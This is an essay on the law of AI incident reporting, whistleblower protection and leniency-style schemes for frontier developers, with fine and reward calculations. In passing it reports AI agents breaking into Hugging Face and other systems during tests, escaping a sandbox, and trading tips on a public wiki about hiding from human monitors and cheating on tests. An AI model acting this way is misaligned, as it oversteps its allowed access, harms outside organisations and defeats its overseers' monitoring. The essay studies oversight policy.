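Rewards for outside reports might lead employees to skip their employer's own channels, which can often fix a problem faster than a regulator. An open internet connection might stay open for months if an engineer waited for the SEC or a court to deal with it.

The SEC's rules are meant to prevent this. The agency may raise an award for someone who first used the company's reporting system. If a person reports internally and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the internal report's date as the date they came to the agency, so they don't lose out to a colleague who went straight there. The SEC can cut an award if a whistleblower interfered with the internal system, though it cut none for this reason in 2025. Because that rule applies to people who undermined the system, the absence of cuts is little evidence of how many people ignored it.

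Most whistleblowers seem to raise the problem inside the company first, even when a large reward is available for reporting it outside. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought False Claims Act suits against drug companies. Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem within the company. They may have said this to present themselves well, but Beri and Baker's cases show a similar pattern. Half of those whistleblowers made their first report internally, while at least 83% made their last one to somebody outside. Many had apparently gone outside after telling their employer and seeing nothing happen.

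The law on retaliation may give employees a stronger reason than the reward does to report outside their company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation protections in the law that created the SEC's program cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager must rely on other, often weaker, protections.

### Paying people who took part

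Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS in Geneva, told the US authorities in 2007 how the bank helped rich Americans hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). He had taken part himself, and prosecutors said he withheld information about his dealings with his biggest client. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008 and spent about two and a half years in prison. In September 2012, a few weeks after his release, the IRS awarded him $104 million.

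Many people disliked seeing Birkenfeld, a convicted man, become rich for exposing a scheme he had helped to run. Rewarding participants could also encourage people to join a scheme in order to report it, or to expand it before reporting it. But participants usually have the best evidence. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and gave the US government the names of thousands of account holders. The Swiss bank amnesty followed. Investigators might have achieved these results without Birkenfeld, but probably much later.

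US tax law treats the organizers of a scheme differently from other participants. The tax authority may reduce the award of a person who planned and initiated the scheme, and must refuse it if a court convicts the person for that role. Birkenfeld had joined a business that already existed, so he received an award despite his conviction. The SEC also considers a whistleblower's guilt, and in 2025 it reduced four awards because the person had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

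A complete ban on paying participants in the wrongdoing would exclude many useful informants. Beri and Baker judged that 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers in their cases were complicit to some degree. The share could be higher in a company where everyone follows the same unsafe practice, since the people who know most about it are usually the ones who carry it out.

Birkenfeld's prison sentence may have discouraged other bankers more than his award encouraged them. He went to prison almost three years before he got any money, and when he came forward he could not be sure of getting any. That wait was short for the tax authority, whose report for 2022 put the average time to pay a large award at about 11 years. A reward also gives no immunity from prosecution, so a guilty employee has to negotiate separately with prosecutors, who may have no say in whether the award is paid.

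## What AI developers and their employees must or may report today

Bradley Birkenfeld exposed tax crimes, so the US government collected money it could share with him. An engineer who reports a leaky sandbox may be describing something legal, in which case there is no fine to waive or share. At the end of 2026, the law clearly punishes AI developers for staying silent in very few of the cases described earlier.

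### California's reporting duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

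Most safety failures fall outside the four kinds of incident the law defines. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model count only if somebody is killed or hurt. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The fourth is the only kind that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

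OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models did not trigger SB 53 either, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

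It is less clear whether the German wiki incident must be reported. OpenAI's agents used the wiki to swap advice on hiding from human monitors, which sounds like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring. But OpenAI could argue that cheating on tests did not make a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties materially more likely. The company makes that judgment first, and if it decides the incident doesn't qualify, the state may never learn of it.

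Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to report some cases of models acting on their own within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But it covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could also have disputed whether that bill required a report.

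In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it proposed covering conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise their confidential information. That would fit the Hugging Face breach well. It would probably not fit the wiki, which anyone could edit, and it would not cover the training errors that exposed models' reasoning to graders.

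The request also makes commercial sense. Exposure had already harmed OpenAI, so a rule that forced its rivals to report similar breaches would do it relatively little further harm. In the notation used earlier, R, a firm's share of the harm from an industry-wide reaction, may be low or even negative for a firm already under scrutiny.

### Who sees the report, and what silence costs

A report to California does not become public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act creates no channel for warning other developers. If Anthropic had reported the open internet connection to California, Meta would not necessarily have learned that it should check its own tests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency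 Services must also publish an annual summary of anonymized and aggregated incidents for the legislature and governor. The summary can come up to a year after an incident, and because there are so few developers, it may have to leave out details that a rival would need in order to keep the reports anonymous.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no fine if they don't. OpenAI's search for rogue agent activity reportedly cost $500,000 a day, so the maximum fine for one unreported incident equals the cost of two days of that search.

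A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. When members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents, the company did not violate this rule merely by declining to answer. A false denial might have violated it, but only if the incidents related to catastrophic risk.

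### Promises that become binding

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, for example, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures its unreleased models and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. With each new model, the company must summarize its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

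A shared unsafe practice that isn't an "incident" can still be illegal if it breaks a promise in the developer's framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its graders never see its models' reasoning, but a fault exposes the reasoning to them for six months. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer has no incident to report. But it has violated its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The act doesn't require the developer to disclose the breach, though the developer could get into further trouble if its next model report described the safeguard as working.

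The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules at least three times. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

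The allegation looks fairly strong, because anyone can compare the framework with the published model reports. But no court has ruled on it, and OpenAI may argue that its other assessments were adequate substitutes. Three violations would cost at most $3 million. The Midas Project had already complained in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk without the protections that OpenAI's framework required (Fortune, 2026).

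Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that companies choose the rules themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every sandbox before use and logging every connection breaks the law if it fails to do either, while one that commits to "appropriate containment" can dispute what is appropriate. If penalties rose without any minimum standard for frameworks, companies would gain more from careful drafting, and the frameworks might get vaguer.

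### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not have required any disclosure in 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may be able to clarify what developers must report.

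New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, developers have 72 hours from when they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that is slow to make that determination can therefore also be slow to report.

Before New York's RAISE Act was final, an amendment cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The higher fine for repeat violations gives a developer some reason to avoid having a first violation on record. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, which also includes incident reporting.

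The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, severe damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer that fails to report can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum in California.

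A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 tells developers how they can comply with the act. It sets a deadline for reporting each type of incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to reduce risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act, but not the code's fixed deadlines.

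| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death or injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; another authority in emergencies | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | The state | $1 million, then $3 million |
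| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories | The AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU act may have required some of the 2026 reports, but its coverage of tests is uncertain. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model reaches the market. KQED reported that the Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, so OpenAI might have had to report only the first model's part in the attack. Anthropic's intrusion from January involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which may have been exempt for the same reason. The timing also helped the companies, because the act's original timetable let the Commission fine these developers only from August 2, 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had published their July reports.

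Confidentiality rules protect what companies tell the AI Office, including OpenAI's report on the wiki. A developer can therefore report a problem promptly, as the law requires, without the public or other developers with the same problem finding out.

### Which disclosures would the law have forced?

The table compares the main failures of 2026 with the duties that already existed. The entries are judgments based on the laws' wording, except for the Hugging Face breach, which a California official ruled out.

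| Failure | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | No | Arguable, since one of the models was already released |
| Intrusions during tests with Irregular | Very unlikely | Arguable for released models, doubtful for early versions |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Arguable, under the rule on deceptive models | Arguable; OpenAI did report it |
| Graders that read models' reasoning | No duty to report, but illegal if it broke the framework | Unlikely to count as an incident |

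Even where a duty to report applied, it would not always have produced a faster report. Anthropic had found three intrusions by July 24 and published them on July 30. If the intrusions had counted as incidents under every law, and Anthropic had recognized this immediately, it would have had to report them by July 27 under New York's rule, July 29 under the EU code and August 8 under California's law. Authorities would have heard three days sooner under New York's deadline and one day sooner under the EU's. The wiki could have been reported weeks sooner, if OpenAI's staff knew about it for as long as they say.

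None of these deadlines would have made Anthropic search its logs in April. California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it doesn't apply to incidents the company hasn't found. California does require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that promised regular log reviews and skipped them would violate its own framework, but each company decides whether to promise them.

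*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules while letting companies design their own safeguards. It adds that California will need to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. The events of 2026 support the second point. The year's most informative accounts of AI failures came from companies, victims, reporters and outside researchers, and the one California official who addressed the biggest incident said that state law had not required a report.

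### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train frontier models, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
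2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that problems get fixed.

The first layer directly addresses the summer's incidents, but all the reports the accord describes go upward inside the company. It creates no duty to tell regulators, victims, competitors or the public, so it would not have compelled any disclosure in 2026. It also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

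The accord could still help with parallel ignorance. An auditor who tested Irregular's sandbox before use might have found the open connection, and a board committee might have asked about the agents' message board that some OpenAI staff saw in May. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already had several of these safeguards and that the safeguards do not always work. The accord helps less when a company already knows about a failure and prefers not to discuss it, because the audit then produces another confidential document.

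The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. A developer might use these meetings to warn the others about a faulty contractor, but the companies might also use them to agree to limit what they disclose. According to the accord, laws or regulations could follow, and that possibility may be the only pressure on a company that ignores the accord.

### What an employee may say

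SB 53 protects some employees who speak up. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the activity behind the danger is lawful. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

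The protection is weak because it covers only some employees and only reports to certain people. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who sets up test environments may not, and a contractor's staff do not. Covered employees are protected when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or other covered employees who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

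Critics blame late changes to the bill. The Assembly amended it on September 5, 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*), and Newsom signed it 24 days later. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts, for example, had included contractors and unpaid advisers. Excluding contractors matters especially for shared failures, because contractors such as Irregular work with several developers at once.

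SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government or their managers. Other employees still have rights under an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects people who make such reports. But section 1102.5 mostly covers violations, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports a leaky sandbox has to believe that it breaks some law, and it may not.

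Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Employees who see a problem can use this channel to warn the people who can stop a test, but it can't force those people to act. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

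The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff who have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in the areas it covers. They can report directly to an authority, and they can go public if the authority takes no suitable action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. Employers cannot make them sign these rights away. From August 2, 2026, the directive explicitly covers breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has run a secure channel for anonymous tips since November 2025.

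But the directive also protects only reports of breaches, although these include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it. If the AI Act exempts a test because the model hasn't been released, an employee who reports the test might not be reporting a breach. And most of these developers' staff work in the US, where a dismissed engineer would normally have to rely on American law.

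The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would address this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an AI-related violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports of such a danger would be protected even if no law had been broken. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and could go to court if the Labor Department did not decide their case in time.

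An engineer who reported an insecure sandbox would have a much better case under this bill than under SB 53, which protects reports of dangers that break no law only if those dangers amount to a catastrophic risk. Courts would still have to decide what "substantial and specific" means. A model that has already entered three organizations' systems is a specific danger, but a training error that might make future models harder to monitor is more speculative, and an employee who reported one could not be sure of winning. The bill offers no financial rewards for reporting. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

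Federal law could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The effect of a federal framework such as the draft Great American AI Act would therefore depend on whether it displaced the state laws and, if so, whether it replaced their reporting duties and protections with better ones.

### What speaking has cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which would have barred him for life from criticizing OpenAI. Refusing meant giving up vested equity worth nearly $2 million, which he said made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The terms also forbade departing employees to mention that the agreement existed.

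After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement terms and promised not to cancel their equity. Kokotajlo therefore didn't lose the money, but he and everyone who signed had to decide without knowing that OpenAI would do this.

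In the earlier calculation, an engineer faced a 60% chance of losing $2 million, for an expected loss of $1.2 million. If a contract like this makes the engineer automatically forfeit their equity for criticizing the company, the expected loss rises to the full $2 million. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024, and Basu reports that it was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion in September 2026. Ignoring dilution, a $2 million stake would have grown to more than $30 million over that period. An employee with that much at risk has a strong reason not to damage the company, even without a punitive contract.

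In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

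California has since adopted some of the letter's requests by requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel and protecting certain reports to the authorities. It has not given employees a right to warn the public, which was the letter's last request. The companies had the most reason to resist that request, because an employee who misjudges a risk could leak trade secrets or security details. But an employee who can speak only to the company and an understaffed regulator depends on one of them to act.

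A new dispute over confidentiality began two days after the White House accord. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Each gives a different account of what led to the dismissals.

Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

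Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. The researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says he had worked on the commitment with OpenAI's top executives and board. He also says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch and two co-authors, who include advocates for AI whistleblowers, tell both stories in an opinion piece that strongly criticizes OpenAI.

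OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and says its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what each person shared, or with whom.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right without that information. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a researcher can do useful safety work and still disclose something they shouldn't. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect those secrets or the researchers' privacy. But the researchers' accounts are specific, and at least two involve contact with outsiders that was part of the researchers' jobs. If OpenAI had approved that contact in general, the question is what limits it had set and whether it had made them clear.

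SB 53 might not protect them even if their accounts are accurate, because talking to METR or another developer is not a protected report. They would have a stronger claim if they had also told managers about a specific catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and if those warnings had contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The researchers said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely. That seems likely whatever OpenAI's reasons were, because colleagues who don't know exactly what was forbidden may avoid anything similar. Employees now have a reason to answer only the questions outside evaluators ask, and to let lawyers handle any talks with rivals about shared risks. The White House accord relies on outside evaluators to check each developer's controls, but evaluators need someone inside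 the company to tell them where to look.

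## What a scheme for AI developers would need

Competition authorities can run leniency programs because cartels are clearly illegal, the fines are large, the authority can waive them, and the members hold evidence against one another. All of these conditions may be missing for a developer with a leaky sandbox, so a scheme for AI developers would have to create them. The hardest to create would be the threat that rivals will report one another, because a developer usually knows only about its own mistakes.

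### What to report, and to whom

The scheme would need a list of practices that developers must report. An entry like "inadequate containment" would be nearly useless, because each company could decide that its own containment was adequate. A better entry would describe something an engineer can check in a log, such as whether a model in a hacking test could reach the internet when the test plan did not allow it. Another could cover any training run in which a grader read the model's chain of thought, even unintentionally.

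Specific entries go out of date quickly. The one about hacking tests would cover the open connection at Irregular and probably OpenAI's escape through an unknown software flaw. It might not cover agents that had permission to browse the web and used it to swap tips on a German wiki. The authority would have to keep revising the list, often after a failure the list didn't cover. The authority could also advise developers on unclear cases. Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to include a body that tells employees whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and companies could use a similar service.

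The law should penalize developers for hiding a listed practice, whether or not the practice itself is illegal. A developer that found an open connection and reported it within 15 days would owe nothing, while one that knew and kept quiet would owe the full fine. This would create a penalty to waive in return for reporting, without requiring legislators to decide how developers should run every test. As in other self-reporting schemes, the law would also have to deter companies from choosing not to look for violations.

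A promise of relief is useful only if the authority that makes it can keep it. In California, the office that receives incident reports could not offer relief, because only the attorney general can seek a penalty. A promise from the attorney general would not bind New York or the European Union. The European Commission is better placed, because its AI Office receives the reports and the Commission imposes the fines. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, similarly says that employees need an agency with the power to act on their reports, as well as protection from retaliation.

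Full relief could go to the first developer that reports a given practice, and partial relief to later ones. But the second developer to report an accidental fault may have needed longer to search, and a race encourages rushed accounts like the one Anthropic published in July and later corrected. A marker would help by letting a developer report that it had found a listed practice, then hold its place for 30 days while it fills in the details. A developer should not get full relief if a victim has already traced the failure to it.

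### Asking every developer the same questions

If a confessing developer has no evidence about anyone else, its report barely raises its rivals' chance of being caught. One possible fix is a rule that every developer receives the same written questions after any confirmed report, with penalties for false answers.

Suppose a developer reports that one of its test environments was open to the internet. The authority removes the developer's name from the report, then asks every frontier developer, and the contractors that test their models, whether any of their environments had an unplanned connection in the past year. Each has 30 days to search its records and must explain what it searched. A senior executive must sign the answer. The authority audits a random sample of the companies that answered no. It does not accept "we haven't looked" as an answer, so a company can no longer stay ignorant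 by leaving its logs unread.

Under such a rule, OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 could have led to questions by July 31 and answers by August 30. The authority could therefore have learned of Google's intrusions about three weeks before they became public on September 19. OpenAI would have had to answer as well. If its staff already knew about the wiki, as unnamed employees told Reuters, the company would have had to admit it or lie when asked about agents' unplanned activity on outside websites, five days before independent researchers published their findings.

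The questions have to be specific, and the authority has to check some of the answers, because weak versions of this idea have failed. In 1973, vinyl chloride makers left the most important study out of their response to a US government call for information on the gas's hazards. In 2026, according to Representative Pat Ryan, OpenAI refused to tell Congress whether it knew of other incidents. The EU's AI Act already provides part of the necessary power, since it lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for incorrect answers. But the EU has no rule requiring that one developer's report lead to questions for all the others.

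This design still needs testing. Developers could abuse it by reporting something trivial to burden their rivals. If a search cost each of five rivals $500,000 a day, the rate reported for OpenAI's, 30 days of searching would cost them $75 million in total. The authority would therefore have to confirm that a practice was serious before asking anyone about it. A trial could start by asking about graders that read models' reasoning, since two developers have already disclosed that fault and it is not known whether Google, Meta and xAI share it. The audits would show how many "no" answers were false or came from searches too shallow to find anything.

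### How large the fine would have to be

The model of cartel leniency can show whether current fines are large enough. Nobody has published an estimate of an AI developer's D, the cost of disclosure that leniency does not remove. This example uses an assumed D of $50 million, the cost of 100 days of searching at the rate reported for OpenAI's search. The chances of being caught are also assumptions, the same as in the cartel example: 10% if nobody reports (p) and 60% once another developer has (q).

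California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a developer of this size, the EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing in November 2026. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. The Commission might well impose much less, so the table also includes a fine of $200 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

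| Fine | Expected cost of silence if rivals are silent | Expected cost of silence if a rival reports | Best choice when D is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (California's maximum) | 0.1 | 0.6 | Stay silent |
| 200 | 20 | 120 | Report if a rival is more than 30% likely to |
| 2,000 (roughly the EU maximum) | 200 | 1,200 | Report whatever rivals do |

Leniency on California's fine cannot outweigh a D of $50 million, because a silent developer would pay only $1 million even if it were certain to be exposed. The fine would have to exceed D/q, or about $83 million, for fear of a rival's report to make any difference. It would have to exceed D/p, or $500 million, for a developer to report even if it fully trusted its rivals to stay silent.

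These results depend heavily on D. If confessing cost a developer $1 billion in lost contracts, then even facing a $2 billion fine, it would report only if it thought a rival was at least 80% likely to do so. The table also leaves out the customers a developer loses when someone else exposes it. If being caught cost a developer D on top of the fine, silence in California would cost at most 60% of $51 million, or about $31 million, which is still less than confessing would cost.

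Fines capped at a percentage of turnover deter less when companies grow this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. With a full year of revenue at that rate, the maximum EU fine would have been about $170 million, a small threat to the much larger company Anthropic became a year later.

With a fine of $200 million, whether a developer keeps quiet depends on the written questions. Without them, q might be only 15%, so silence would cost at most $30 million and the developer would keep quiet. A guilty developer that is asked has to decide whether to lie. Suppose a false answer has a 30% chance of being exposed, through an audit or an employee, and doubles the fine to $400 million. Lying then has an expected cost of $120 million, the same as a 60% chance of paying the original fine.

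The authority wants the developer to admit the practice, so admitting it has to cost less than lying. If a developer that admits the practice only when asked gets half off the fine, it pays $100 million plus D, or $150 million in total, and lying would cost it less. The next table, also in millions of dollars, compares two ways to make admitting the better choice. The last column shows the minimum probability a developer must assign to a rival reporting for it to be worth reporting first.

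| Terms | Cost of admitting when asked | Expected cost of lying | Threshold for reporting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half off for admitting; lying doubles the fine | 150 | 120 | 30% |
| 75% off for admitting; lying doubles the fine | 100 | 120 | 38% |
| Half off for admitting; lying triples the fine | 150 | 180 | 23% |

Both changes give developers more reason to be honest, but a larger discount also gives them less reason to report before the questions come. A heavier penalty for lying gives them more reason to report first. It also makes mistakes riskier for developers, so the law would have to distinguish a lie from an honest search that missed something, as Anthropic's first search did.

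### What an employee could gain

Neither California nor the EU pays people who report AI developers. If they offered 10% to 30% of the fine, as the SEC does, an informant would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from a $1 million fine. By the earlier estimate, an OpenAI stake worth $2 million in early 2024 could have grown to more than $30 million by September 2026. An employee with a 60% chance of losing $30 million faces an expected loss of $18 million, 60 times the largest of those awards. If the scheme also copied the SEC's rule of paying only when sanctions exceed $1 million, there might be no award, because California's maximum fine for one violation doesn't exceed that amount.

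With a fine of $200 million, the award would be $20 million to $60 million. An informant with an even chance of receiving it could expect $10 million to $30 million, so only a high award rate would cover the risk. If the fine were the EU maximum, even the lowest rate would pay $200 million. Banning companies from canceling the equity of people who report to an authority would be far cheaper than offering awards large enough to outweigh that threat.

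Beri and Baker suggest awards above 30% unless the fines are very high, because informants may give up unusually lucrative careers. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. But they would keep the award below the fine. If the fine were $100 million and the award $120 million, a company and an employee could break the law together, report it and share the extra $20 million.

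Their office would also accept anonymous tips, and they suggest special visas for informants from abroad. They advise introducing rewards gradually, because companies might use a very generous program as an excuse to resist audits. The only other paper they know of on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), is more theoretical. They assume that AI regulations with substantial penalties exist, but at the end of 2026 few such rules cover the failures in question.

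Rewards can also conflict with leniency. Suppose an engineer reports a hidden fault, and the company, suspecting this, confesses a day later and gets full relief. If the award is a share of the fine, the engineer gets nothing. The authority could deny full relief once it has received an employee's tip, as the US Antitrust Division can. It could also base the award on the fine the company would otherwise have paid, and pay it from a fund.

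An engineer who ran the unsafe tests may fear punishment as well as dismissal. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes a US Justice Department policy under which someone who played a minor part in an offense could get both an agreement not to prosecute and a financial award. An AI scheme that imposed personal penalties would need a similar rule.

Some critics object to paying for tips at all. *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, compares the SEC's program to tax farming, in which ancient Rome licensed private contractors to collect taxes. The contractors cared about short-term revenue and had little reason to treat taxpayers fairly. The essay predicts more abuse once informants use AI. An office that oversees AI developers would probably receive many AI-written tips and would need enough staff to reject the bad ones.

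### Smuggled chips and insured fines

In the related field of export controls, the U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report illegal exports, such as smuggled AI chips, 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) from Sen. Mark Warner's office. It was pending in the House on June 11, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

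The bill is designed to avoid some of the SEC's problems. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and would have to update the informant at least every 90 days. The department could bar people who repeatedly sent tips that were not credible. Informants seeking an award would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury.

Other parts of the bill would suit AI safety less well. It generally denies awards for information learned through certain compliance or audit roles, unless the person told the company at least 120 days earlier. In an AI developer, a broad version of this exclusion could cover the safety staff most likely to notice a fault, and 120 days is a long wait when the fault is an open sandbox. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* reports that the House version pays only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million.

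In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, expects the program to pay for itself out of new penalties. That seems plausible for smuggling, where the fines can be large. A similar office that relied on California's $1 million fines would struggle to cover its costs. The bill covers only export violations, so an engineer who reported an insecure sandbox would get nothing.

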